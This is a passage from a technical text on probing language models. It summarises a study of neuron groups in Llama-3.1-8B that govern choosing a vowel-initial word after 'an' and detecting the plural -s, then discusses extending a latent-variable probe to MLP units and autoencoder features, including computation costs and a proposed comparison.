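Intrinsic probing usually searches one layer at a time, but a single layer may also be the wrong boundary for the search. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, searched Llama-3.1-8B for MLP units that repeatedly influence the same predictions. They used ten million text prompts and specified no behaviours in advance.

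One group of six units, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing them changed most predictions substantially, with a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four general-purpose units, out of the 86,016 MLP units in those layers, barely changed the predictions (0.053). The general-purpose units rank among the most influential in their layers for more than 20 per cent of all prompts. Another group, with nine units in the first seven layers, detects the plural *-s*. Without it, the model's top prediction after "Finally, some NGOs" changes from "are" to "leaders".

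A search for the top 50 neurons in one layer would find at most one or two members of such a group, and they might look unimportant. In the "an" group, removing any single unit made almost no difference.

These groups cover a limited part of what the model does. For 10.3 per cent of new prompts, Shilov and colleagues found a group of at most 128 units that accounted for the contribution of at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for a random baseline. Grammar groups made up 2.9 per cent of the groups they classified but covered 15.3 per cent of the prompts those groups explained. The search may have missed other groups, so the remaining prompts don't show that most behaviour is spread across many units.

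### Other inputs for the latent-variable probe

The vector r in the latent-variable probe can hold MLP activations, autoencoder features or units from several layers instead of the coordinates of a layer output. The lower bound, the sampling and the greedy selection stay the same.

Using autoencoder features would remove one of the probe's weaknesses, that it treats missing neurons as zeros. Zero is the usual value of a feature and means that the feature is absent. MLP units could come closer to behaving this way if the researcher kept only the largest activations and split each unit by sign. A probe could then use different weights for the English and Spanish sides of unit 12056.

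The computation required grows with the number of units but remains manageable. One MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units, almost 19 times as many as a layer of m-BERT has neurons. With 10,000 validation words and three genders, greedy selection of 50 units would take about 21 billion multiplications, compared with 1.1 billion for m-BERT. The table for conditional Poisson sampling would grow to about 103 million entries if it covered every subset size, but limiting subsets to 100 units would keep it to 1.4 million.

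That limit would also help training. Without it, Poisson sampling with probabilities near 0.5 would draw about 7,000 units at a time, which is even further than in m-BERT from the sizes that greedy selection uses. Rare features are a separate problem, because a feature that is active for 1 word in 1,000 rarely affects a prediction during training, so the probe needs many more labelled words to learn a useful weight for it.

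If the probe could also learn a rotation of its input, it would find the single direction that predicts the labels, and every linearly readable two-valued property would appear to be concentrated in one unit. The number of selected units is therefore informative only if something other than the labels defines the units, such as the network's architecture or an autoencoder trained without the labels.

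To compare these units directly, a researcher could run the same selection on the same words with four kinds of input: layer outputs, random rotations of those outputs, MLP activations and autoencoder features. They would then train a new probe on each final list of units and plot its normalised mutual information (NMI) against the number of units. The rotated outputs would show how concentrated a property looks in arbitrary coordinates. If m-BERT's own neurons did no better than the rotated coordinates, the lists in the earlier studies would be short because of the search rather than because of how the model organises grammar.
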